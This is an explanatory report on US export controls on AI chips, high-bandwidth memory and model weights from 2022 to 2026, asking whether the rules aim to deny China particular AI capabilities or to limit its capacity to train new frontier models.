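# What AI Chip Export Controls Target: Existing Capabilities or the Capacity to Train New Models

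## What do the chip controls restrict, and what does a released model hand over?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports, mainly to China, of the advanced chips that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which also cover the machines that make the chips and, since December 2024, a type of fast memory used in them. The rules do not cover AI models that developers have published for anyone to download, so a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips can still get some very capable models for free. How much that matters depends on what the controls are meant to achieve, which analysts disagree about.

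Earlier US controls mostly targeted particular buyers. The first Trump administration, for example, added Chinese firms such as Huawei to a list of restricted parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. A known weakness of this approach was that named buyers could evade the controls. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the university kept getting the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. In October 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers and applied its new chip controls to China as a whole.

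### Training, weights and running a model

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the Diffusion Rule, opens by describing how developers make one. They first design the arrangement of the operations (the architecture) and write it as code. At this stage the outputs are close to meaningless. The developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm scores its outputs and gradually improves them by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each operation counts.

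The weights are the expensive part of a model. BIS noted that architectures and supporting code are often already public, and that a competitor may find it much easier to reverse-engineer them than to train new weights. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Running a trained model, or inference, applies the same operations to new inputs without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it.

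The two activities require vastly different numbers of chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, called training compute. A run of 10^26 operations, a round number chosen for illustration, would take one chip more than 10,000 years at 300 trillion operations a second, which CSIS gives as one of the thresholds in the October 2022 rule. Forty thousand of these chips would need a little over three months, even if they all ran at full speed throughout, which never happens in practice.

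Those 40,000 chips also have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections between them can limit the whole cluster. For that reason, the 2022 rule had a second test, a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. CSIS reads this test as a way to restrict data center chips without restricting the powerful processors in video game consoles. Slow memory can also limit a cluster, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. The law firm Thompson Hine describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind packaged with AI chips, as critical both to training and to inference at scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed this memory under export controls.

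The computing power needed to train the largest models also keeps rising. In January 2025 BIS wrote that leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and were still increasing it by several multiples each year. If it triples each year, a cluster just large enough for one year's biggest training run will be nine times too small to do the biggest run two years later in the same number of weeks. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, soon loses that status.

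### Licenses, presumptions and TPP

BIS has put AI chips on a list of items that need a license for sale to China, but it has not formally banned their sale. BIS and other agencies review each application under a presumption that BIS has published in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the seller can expect approval unless the agencies find a problem. Under case-by-case review, the agencies presume neither approval nor denial. Under a presumption of denial, they start by assuming they will refuse, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) chose that policy for most applications under the October 2022 rule. CSIS described the resulting license requirement as a ban in practice.

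Whether a license is presumed denied appears to matter a good deal to sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. Applicants must still certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped. BIS can refuse a license even when the applicant meets these requirements.

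The requirement also covers chips that never pass through the United States. Foreign factories make many of the restricted chips, but they use American software, technology or tools, so BIS asserts jurisdiction over their products under the foreign direct product rule. Without the rule, Asian factories could ship chips straight to Chinese customers, and so could Nvidia's foreign competitors.

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a speed score called total processing performance, or TPP. Roughly, it is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

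TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 600 × 8 is also 4,800, so the score is about the same whichever speed the manufacturer advertises. The October 2022 rule already used this product, but companies complained that they could calculate it in several ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave it a single definition and its present name, total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, whether the chip is training a model or generating a chatbot's reply.

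For most of this period, a Chinese company could also use a restricted chip without importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in a third country could therefore buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. BIS limited this practice in November 2026, and its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as treating rented computing more like shipped chips.

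The new rule applies to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold equals the combined TPP of 2,500 chips rated at 4,800 each, or of fewer, faster chips. BIS counts linked data centers as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading the work across them.

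### The sequence of rules

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires a license for advanced AI chips, and for computers containing them, that go to China, and presumes denial. It also restricts chipmaking equipment and supplies for Chinese supercomputers. |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the thresholds in TPP, takes in some weaker chips that are still useful for training, and extends the license requirement to more countries. In force from November 17, 2023. |
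| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the Diffusion Rule: a license for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions, and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies have until May 15, 2025 to comply. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, as Morrison Foerster recount. |
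| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to case-by-case review for buyers in China, under conditions. |
| November 2026 | BIS requires a license for chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. |

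The Diffusion Rule was the only one of these to control model weights, and it covered only closed models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed that control in November 2026 without ever having enforced it. The older restrictions on Chinese buyers stayed in force throughout. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters that its leniency did not extend to chips for companies with headquarters or a parent in China, because the license requirement for those companies was older than the Diffusion Rule.

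### One download, three quantities

Suppose that a developer releases the weights of a frontier model and a laboratory in Shanghai downloads them. The laboratory then has a complete copy of the model, which it can run on a fairly small number of chips for any task the model is good at, such as writing software or analyzing satellite images. It can also modify the model and examine its internals, which a customer who rents access cannot do. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on the laboratory's own data, costs a small fraction of the original training run and can give the model a new specialty or remove its refusals. Neither the US government nor the developer can later take these abilities away.

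The laboratory's gain is part of its country's *capability stock*, meaning what the models the country already holds can do. This is an analyst's term that BIS does not use. A download raises the stock immediately if the new model is better than any the country already had, and otherwise adds little.

The released model gives the laboratory no additional chips. To train a successor, the laboratory needs a cluster as large as frontier training requires at that time. It also needs further chips for the many smaller runs that come first, because developers don't know in advance which architecture or mixture of data will work best, and most of the ideas they test fail. The laboratory can skip some of this work by copying the design choices that the released files reveal, but the developer has usually kept private its training data and its record of what did not work. The laboratory would therefore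 need *training capacity*, meaning the chips, electric power and skill with which a country can keep training new frontier models.

Chips also limit how widely the laboratory can use the model it has just acquired. A few servers are enough for its own researchers, but if each server can handle 100 people at a time, an app with ten million simultaneous users needs 100,000 servers. The same calculation applies when the users are software agents. *Running capacity* means the chips available to operate trained models, and it determines how many copies can work at once.

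Training AI models and running them require largely the same hardware. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among serving customers, running experiments and its next large training run, so a popular product can leave fewer chips for experiments and training. If an export license lets the company buy another 10,000 chips, it can use them for any of the three.

### Two readings of the controls

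There are two common readings of the controls, both reconstructed by analysts. On the *capability-denial reading*, the United States wants to deny a rival particular AI capabilities, such as help with designing weapons or breaking into computer networks. Chips matter because the rival needs them to build models with these capabilities. On this reading, the controls succeed to the extent that the rival's models lack these capabilities, so publishing a model that has one of them gives the rival what the controls were meant to withhold.

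On the *training-capacity reading*, the United States wants to limit a rival's ability to train successive generations of frontier models at the pace of the leading American developers, because any single model soon falls behind. The measures of success are then the size of the rival's clusters and how far its own new models trail the frontier. A rival can download a model released this year, but to have next year's it will need chips to train one or another developer willing to release one.

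## What have US officials said the controls are for?

US officials have not formally adopted either reading, and their statements partly support both. In the weeks before the first rule, White House officials talked mostly about staying far ahead of China in a few technologies. The Commerce Department then justified the rule mostly by citing Chinese weapons and surveillance. Officials have since given both kinds of reason, and from 2025 they have sometimes also cited the training of AI models.

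### September 2022: a lead in chips

On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies technological competition with China. The White House transcript includes only a few sentences on export controls, and most of the speech is about chip factories, visas for scientists and alliances. Sullivan said the United States had long taken a "sliding scale" approach, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies. Under such a policy, exporters can sell an older product once a newer one has replaced it at home, so the rival keeps improving and the gap stays about the same. Sullivan said this approach no longer fitted the situation, and that in foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", the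 country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022), Wolf, a trade lawyer and former BIS official, called Sullivan's speech "transformational". He said the United States had used export controls against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War partly for strategic ends. From the 1990s, it and its allies restricted items with an identifiable connection to weapons, such as electronics that can survive radiation, and avoided singling out countries. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress asked for controls based on a wider sense of national security but did not define it. In Wolf's view, neither the Trump nor the Biden administration had explained it until Sullivan did.

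The lead Sullivan described was in chips, not in AI models. He named AI among the computing technologies he expected to be especially important in the coming decade, and he raised the idea of a national resource that would give American researchers access to advanced AI, but he said nothing about training models. An analyst who cites the speech for the training-capacity reading has to assume that a country that lags in chips will also lag in training, which is reasonable. The speech is harder to fit to the capability-denial reading, because someone who wants the largest possible lead would object to any Chinese progress in advanced chips, whatever the chips are for, and not just to progress that gives China particular capabilities.

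One of his examples, however, was about taking away something an adversary can already do. He said allied controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and he concluded that controls could over time "degrade their battlefield capabilities". But that capability depends on a continuing supply of hardware, so nobody could restore it by downloading a file.

Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, explained how the administration decided what to restrict. In a public discussion transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022), he said that it looked for technologies that are hard for a country to build itself because they take a long time and many skilled engineers. His main example was chipmaking machines. He said it made no sense to restrict something that a rival could replicate "basically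 overnight" or that another country's companies would sell instead. For the most critical technologies, the goal was to "extend absolute advantage".

Chhabra was not talking about AI models, but a control on a model with public weights would clearly fail his test, because a laboratory can copy the model in an afternoon, while controls on chips and the machines that make them would pass. Discussing American investment in foreign technology companies, he also described the problem as "technology acceleration", because investors bring know-how and attract other money, which helps a technology develop faster. This concern about how fast a rival improves fits the training-capacity reading better than it fits a fixed list of forbidden capabilities.

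### October 2022: weapons, surveillance and "further develop AI"

When the rule came out on October 7, its stated reasons were much more military. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the Chinese military was already using advanced chips and supercomputers to make faster and more accurate decisions, plan operations and logistics, and improve autonomous systems for tasks such as electronic warfare, radar and jamming. It also said weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the authorities were monitoring and tracking citizens with AI surveillance tools, which depend on processing huge amounts of data.

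This is a list of things that the United States does not want China to be able to do, but it is weaker evidence for the capability-denial reading than it first appears, because much of it has little to do with AI models. A laboratory that simulates a nuclear explosion needs a great deal of computing power and its own physics software, and a released language model would give it neither. For these uses the chips themselves supply the capability, so withholding them would matter even if every AI model were free. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the rule, so it is not surprising that BIS was thinking about supercomputers at least as much as about downloadable models.

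BIS then said it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain the chips or "further develop AI" and supercomputing capabilities "for uses that are contrary" to American interests. "Further develop" describes an ongoing activity, which fits the training-capacity reading, but the phrase about uses points to particular military and surveillance applications. Quoting either phrase alone can make BIS appear to favor one reading.

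BIS restricted chips for the whole of China, but the breadth of the rule does not show whether the agency wanted only to stop hostile uses or to slow down Chinese AI in general. An agency that wanted only to stop military uses would probably still restrict the whole country if it could not tell military buyers from civilian ones. BIS wrote that military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which items are for military purposes. It raised this in explaining new limits on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips, but the same reasoning applies to the chips themselves.

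The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), quotes officials who differed in emphasis. Under Secretary Alan Estevez gave the narrower aim, describing his "north star" as keeping sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services. Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler began with China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, then said it was using its supercomputing capabilities for surveillance and military modernization. She added that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation". She presented the progress of China's AI industry as part of the problem, but did not say that the United States wanted to slow the industry as such.

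BIS also wrote that China's ability to "produce indigenously" the kinds of chips that the rule covers would be contrary to American security interests. This objection concerns a more distant future than the list of weapons does. A restriction on chipmaking machines mainly affects what Chinese companies will be able to buy from domestic suppliers in later years, and it does not affect the chips that a Chinese laboratory already owns. The objection makes sense on either reading, but it matters more to someone who thinks that China must keep buying chips to keep up.

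### January 2025: "models or the ability to develop them"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discussed AI models at length for the first time in the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS described its 2022 controls in a new way there, writing that it had wanted to prevent certain foreign military and intelligence services from gaining the ability to "indigenously develop" advanced weapons modeling and advanced AI capabilities.

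Advocates of the training-capacity reading can cite this sentence because it describes the aim as preventing the ability to develop AI, not the possession of it. But the sentence departs from the 2022 text in two ways. In 2022 BIS used the word "indigenously" about the production of chips, while in 2025 it applied the word to the development of AI. It also narrowed the target. The stated aim in 2022 was to limit what China could do, while the 2025 version mentions only military and intelligence services, although the best-known Chinese developers of frontier models are companies. A few pages later BIS summarized the 2022 rule again in terms closer to the original, saying that the chips could help China develop better data processing and analysis, including through AI, and so modernize its military, design weapons and carry out surveillance. That summary does not include the phrase about indigenous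 development. Both descriptions are official, but BIS gave them more than two years after the 2022 rule.

The preamble is better evidence of what BIS wanted in January 2025. The first benefit it lists for the new rule is a lower risk that countries or end users of concern would obtain "the most advanced AI models or the ability to develop them". The rule had a separate license requirement for each target. The requirement for closed weights protected the models, and the requirement for chips limited the ability to develop them. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for certain quantities of chips large enough for training.

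BIS gave different reasons for the two. Its case for protecting models is the clearest official argument for capability denial. Citing US intelligence and homeland security assessments, it warned that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help people without expert knowledge build weapons of mass destruction, for example if a model trained on chemical or biological data offered protocols and troubleshooting advice. These dangers come from having the model, so a terrorist group with a stolen copy would be as dangerous as one that had trained the model itself. BIS also noted that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

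Even so, BIS did not claim that it could permanently stop such capabilities from spreading. It wrote that the risk might be most acute at the "constantly advancing frontier", and it wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the best weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. It chose not to require licenses for open weights and placed no new limits on using closed models through apps. On this view, the controls deny capabilities only temporarily, so an official who holds it can accept that a rival will have today's capabilities in two years, as long as the rival does not have them now.

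BIS gave one reason for controlling chips to China and another for most of the world. It said it had restricted chips for China and other countries of concern because their military and intelligence services could use "even small quantities". For other countries, it was now restricting quantities "sufficient to train" the most advanced models. So in the rule where it discussed training most, BIS did not give training as its original reason for keeping chips out of China. It worried about training clusters elsewhere, partly because Chinese entities could obtain chips and weights held in third countries. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries.

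The argument about small quantities fits poorly with the training-capacity reading. A few dozen chips are useless for training a frontier model, though they may be very useful for weapons calculations or for running an existing model. One reply is that small shipments add up, so a regulator who wants to prevent large clusters in China would have to refuse small orders too. BIS seems to have seen no tension, since it called its new controls on large clusters "a logical extension" of the old ones.

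The preamble also mentions leadership, but partly as a reason to export. BIS wrote that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad and store their models there to serve foreign customers, and that hindering them could weaken the American lead. It therefore allowed for sales to close allies and to companies that accepted security conditions. Leadership can justify granting a license as easily as refusing one, which became important a year later.

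### 2025: DeepSeek and the new administration

Two weeks after BIS published the Diffusion Rule, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, appeared at his Senate confirmation hearing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just attracted worldwide attention with its R1 model, and Senator Deb Fischer asked how Lutnick would respond to Chinese threats in technology. In Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, he blames American help. He said DeepSeek had been able to rely on "Meta's open platform", meaning the models whose weights Meta publishes. He also said that Nvidia chips, which DeepSeek had bought in large numbers by getting around the rules, drove its model, and added, "It's got to end."

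Press coverage focused on the chips. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025) opened with Lutnick's remark about Nvidia and his suggestion that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. His remark about Meta is at least as interesting, because officials have seldom discussed a released model and a shipment of chips together. On the report's two readings, Meta had added to China's existing capabilities and Nvidia to its capacity to train new models. Lutnick did not distinguish between them; he objected that both came from the United States, saying "stop using our tools to compete with us".

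Taken literally, Lutnick's remarks fit neither reading. He wanted to stop American assistance, but he also said that if the Chinese were going to compete, they should be left to compete. On that view, a Chinese frontier model trained on Chinese chips would not be a policy failure. A few sentences from a nominee answering a friendly senator are limited evidence, but they show that a senior official could regard open weights and chips as parts of one problem, even though BIS restricts only the chips.

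In a February 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure", arguing that the company had needed a large stock of advanced American chips to train its model, including Nvidia's H800 and possibly the faster H100. They blamed the Commerce Department for giving in to corporate lobbying and closing a loophole too late. Warren and Hawley judged the controls by whether a Chinese company could get the hardware for training, which is also the standard in the training-capacity reading. But they were legislators criticizing the policy, so their letter is evidence of what the two senators expected of the controls, not of what BIS intended.

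Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS, told Warren in written answers, also published by the Senate Banking Committee, that the United States should use export controls to maintain its global leadership in AI and to keep cutting-edge AI technology, "wherever located", away from its adversaries. His statement also combines two aims. Leadership is relative, so the United States can lose it even if China never acquires a dangerous capability. Keeping the technology itself away from adversaries sounds more like capability denial, although "AI technology" is vague enough to include chips, weights and know-how. Kessler objected to the Diffusion Rule's burdens but did not dispute its goal.

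In another answer, Kessler said the first Trump administration's controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which factories use to print the finest features on chips, had proved effective "in slowing the development" of China's semiconductor industry. He counted a slowdown as success and did not claim that the controls had stopped the industry. Like Sullivan, he was talking about chips rather than AI models.

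### January 2026: a smaller lead

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. To justify loosening the control, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leadership in AI. The rule's background section does not mention nuclear weapons, surveillance or any other feared use, although applicants must still certify that a sale does not break separate restrictions on particular users and uses.

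BIS did not explain in that section how selling better chips to China would keep the United States ahead. The usual argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. BIS did say that the conditions it attached were meant to ensure, among other things, that China's advanced computing would not so far exceed what the United States has or can supply that it harmed American security.

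Sullivan had wanted the largest lead the United States could get, whereas BIS was now asking only that China not overtake it. The comparison is slightly unfair, since BIS was describing the conditions for one class of chips and still presumed it would deny licenses for faster ones, but the change of tone is clear. The new goal is also about how much computing power each country has, not what anyone might do with it, so it resembles the training-capacity reading more than the capability-denial reading. It is a weak form of the training-capacity reading, though, because a country with nearly as much computing power as the United States could train frontier models at nearly the American pace.

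Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the policy differently. On November 13, 2026, he complained on television that the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and denied accusations of sending restricted ones to China. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports that he said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". BIS, however, had been willing since January to consider allowing the sale of the H100's successor, the H200, to China. Either Bessent was using "H100s" to mean a whole generation of chips, or the Treasury and Commerce departments disagreed about which chips China could buy.

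US officials disagreed about enforcement. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the entity list, the government's list of restricted parties, but "Commerce has the pen". His stated concern, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), was that any leakage of chips gives China an advantage and hurts American companies in the AI race. Because a race depends on relative speed, his remark fits the reading that the controls target the capacity to train new models, though chips used to serve customers also help companies compete.

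In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, Trump acknowledges the tension between the departments and suggests that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. He said that relations were very good and that he understood both sides. This reason for restraint has nothing to do with AI. The delay is weak evidence about the purpose of the controls, because officials who agreed on that purpose could still have postponed a step to protect trade talks.

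### November 2026: training, and running

Three days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the remote access rule, which requires a license for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states in its summary that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies based in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order requires agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence".

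Of all the official statements about China, this one comes closest to the view that the controls target the capacity to train new models. It refers to training by companies in general and does not mention the military or intelligence agencies. But in the background section, BIS described the same restrictions more broadly, writing that the rule would prevent the use of certain chips at a level of computing power suitable for "training or running" advanced models. By that description, the controls would also limit a Chinese company that had downloaded all its models and only wanted to run them at scale.

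BIS said the models were dangerous because they could support military and intelligence activities, such as the development of more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, targeted cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Its concern was therefore that rented chips could be used to train models with threatening capabilities. Officials who reason this way want to limit training because of what the resulting models could do, so the two readings can describe different stages of the same argument.

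Limiting a rival's capacity to train models does not stop it from getting a capability in some other way, for example by downloading a released model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. BIS did not address this case in the remote access rule's summary or list of threats. It had come closest to doing so in the Diffusion Rule, when it decided that open weights needed no license.

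In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also stated that the purpose was to make sure nobody could circumvent existing restrictions by renting computing power in a third country. This aim does not depend on any theory of AI, because it takes the existing restrictions and their purpose as given. In the rule itself, BIS wrote of "a logical extension", the phrase it had used in January 2025 for controls on large clusters.

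### Legal reasons and strategic aims

Across these four years, the military reasons changed less than the strategic ones. BIS cited weapons of mass destruction in 2022, in January 2025 and in November 2026. It added cyberattacks as AI models improved. Surveillance of citizens was prominent in 2022 but is missing from its examples in the remote access rule. On strategy, Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, while the H200 rule set conditions meant to stop China from pulling ahead. The military argument may have been more stable because BIS has a legal use for it.

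An agency can restrict exports only for purposes that the law recognizes, and the Export Control Reform Act recognizes broad ones. Kessler quoted its statement that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted another passage of the Act, which directs it to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. So BIS could lawfully cite either leadership or military danger. But a refusal to sell chips to an ordinary Chinese internet company is easier to defend to courts, allies and the company if the reason is military. Wolf told Schneider and Zhang that the laws of many allies are almost entirely about lists of items with weapons applications.

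Procedure may also explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote about present military uses in October 2022, when Sullivan and Chhabra had talked about long-term advantage in September. The 2018 law's section on emerging and foundational technologies would have required BIS to publish a proposal and invite comments before acting. BIS declined to use that section for its controls on chipmaking equipment, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions, and claiming urgency gave it a reason to stress what China was already doing. Wolf observed that the whole rule was about emerging and foundational technologies, whatever BIS called it, and he suspected that officials also feared companies would stockpile if warned.

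The military reasons were not necessarily a pretext. When Schneider asked Wolf whether the United States simply wanted a long-term economic edge, Wolf answered that nothing in the rule suggested a purely economic motive. In his account, the argument was still about weapons but started several steps further back than usual: modern weapons need advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which need special machines and skilled people. He also said that BIS was carrying out Sullivan's instructions. If he is right, the speech and the rule describe the same policy, and the military case was sincere as well as the best way for BIS to defend that policy.

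Analysts sometimes give small differences of wording too much weight. Wolf pointed out that at least the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy must clear anything the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes, and that this process can produce inconsistent results. The process was even more unusual in November 2026, when BIS announced that the remote access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The use of "train" in the summary and "training or running" in the background section may reflect a considered view that training matters most, but it could just as well be because different people drafted the two sections.

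Sullivan was setting out a strategy he did not have to defend in court, Lutnick was seeking Senate confirmation, and Bessent was in a public quarrel with another department. They could speak more freely than BIS, but for the same reason their statements did not bind BIS when it decided which chips needed a license.

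## What do the rules' thresholds and exemptions show about their target?

Officials can give several reasons for a rule, but BIS must choose one number for each limit and decide what to exempt. An agency that feared a few dangerous uses would probably choose different numbers from one that feared large training runs, so these choices are evidence of what BIS was targeting. The evidence is mixed. BIS originally set its limit for China at close to zero chips, while in the Diffusion Rule it tied the limits for most other countries to the size of frontier training clusters. Its two 2026 rules follow neither pattern exactly.

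### Small quantities for China, training clusters elsewhere

Under the October 2022 controls, a Chinese laboratory needs a license for a single restricted chip, and until 2026 it faced the same presumption of denial as a company that wanted 50,000. This fits BIS's concern about "even small quantities", but a threshold of zero is also the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to add up the purchases of related companies.

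Some details suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was thinking about clusters too. A chip needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (roughly, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into small chips that each stayed below 4,800, and the buyer could install more of them. BIS also had a lighter procedure, based on advance notice, for fast chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centers, such as those in gaming computers. The intended customer should matter little if one fast chip is dangerous in itself. In January 2025, BIS said that officials reviewing such a notice would look for ties to military or intelligence organizations and ask whether the buyer planned to combine the chips into a data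 center cluster, and how large it would be.

For most other countries, the Diffusion Rule set limits that were explicitly based on training. The table converts these limits into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data center chip. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
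|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's total under ordinary licenses, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

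These limits applied to countries such as India and Brazil, which were neither under an arms embargo nor among the 18 allies that BIS largely exempted. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its total and then refuse. A country's total could double if its government gave security assurances.

BIS said it had studied the clusters needed to train the largest models, estimated how fast they would grow, and set each company limit about 12 months, "or one generation", behind. The limits therefore rose almost every quarter. A company in India could have trained large models, but only on clusters of a size that the leading developers had outgrown a year earlier. These limits almost exactly fit the reading that the controls target the capacity to train new models.

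The Diffusion Rule was for other countries, though, and BIS never enforced it. BIS wrote in the same document that it was making no changes for China. The rule therefore shows that BIS knew how to write a limit around frontier training and had not written the China controls that way. BIS worried that Chinese companies might get hold of clusters in third countries, but that is only indirect evidence about the China controls.

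### What the controls on chipmaking machines imply

A shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a factory with the right machines can add more every month for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its October 2023 rules reinforced earlier limits on China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. When the bureau extended the equipment controls in December 2024, it said the purpose of some new provisions was "to impair the capability to produce" the most advanced types of chip.

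Equipment controls that impair production without ending it are useful only if the quantity of chips matters. Suppose the controls cut the output of Chinese factories from a million AI chips a year to 200,000. The Chinese military could still have all the chips it needed for weapons calculations, because it would get them first, but Chinese AI companies would have far fewer for training and for serving customers. The controls therefore make more sense as a limit on national computing power than as a way to deny small quantities to particular users. This argument is weaker if BIS hoped to stop advanced production altogether, as it may have.

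The December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) still gives a military background, linking China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry to military-civil fusion. Such an industry would make every other limit in the rules irrelevant, so the equipment controls are needed in the long run whether the rules target existing capabilities or the capacity to train new models.

Chinese chip designers could also avoid the problem by having a foreign factory make their chips. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule BIS issued in January 2025, was meant to help such factories spot orders that might end up with the wrong customer. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data center chip unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explain that in November 2026 BIS left factories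 fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. BIS thus restricts who can design and order AI chips, regardless of what models will run on them.

### The rise and fall of 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled model weights differently, since a thief who copies the weights once has the whole model. The Diffusion Rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it made no allowance for small quantities. BIS wrote that the risk from "even one case of diversion" was extreme, and it presumed that it would deny license applications for most of the world. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries could receive the weights without a license if they took security measures. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign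 companies' models, on the grounds that the companies had trained them on chips made with American technology.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations based partly on danger and partly on whether a control could still work. It used training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It judged that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. Models below that level already had what BIS called "concerning capabilities", but copies were stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective.

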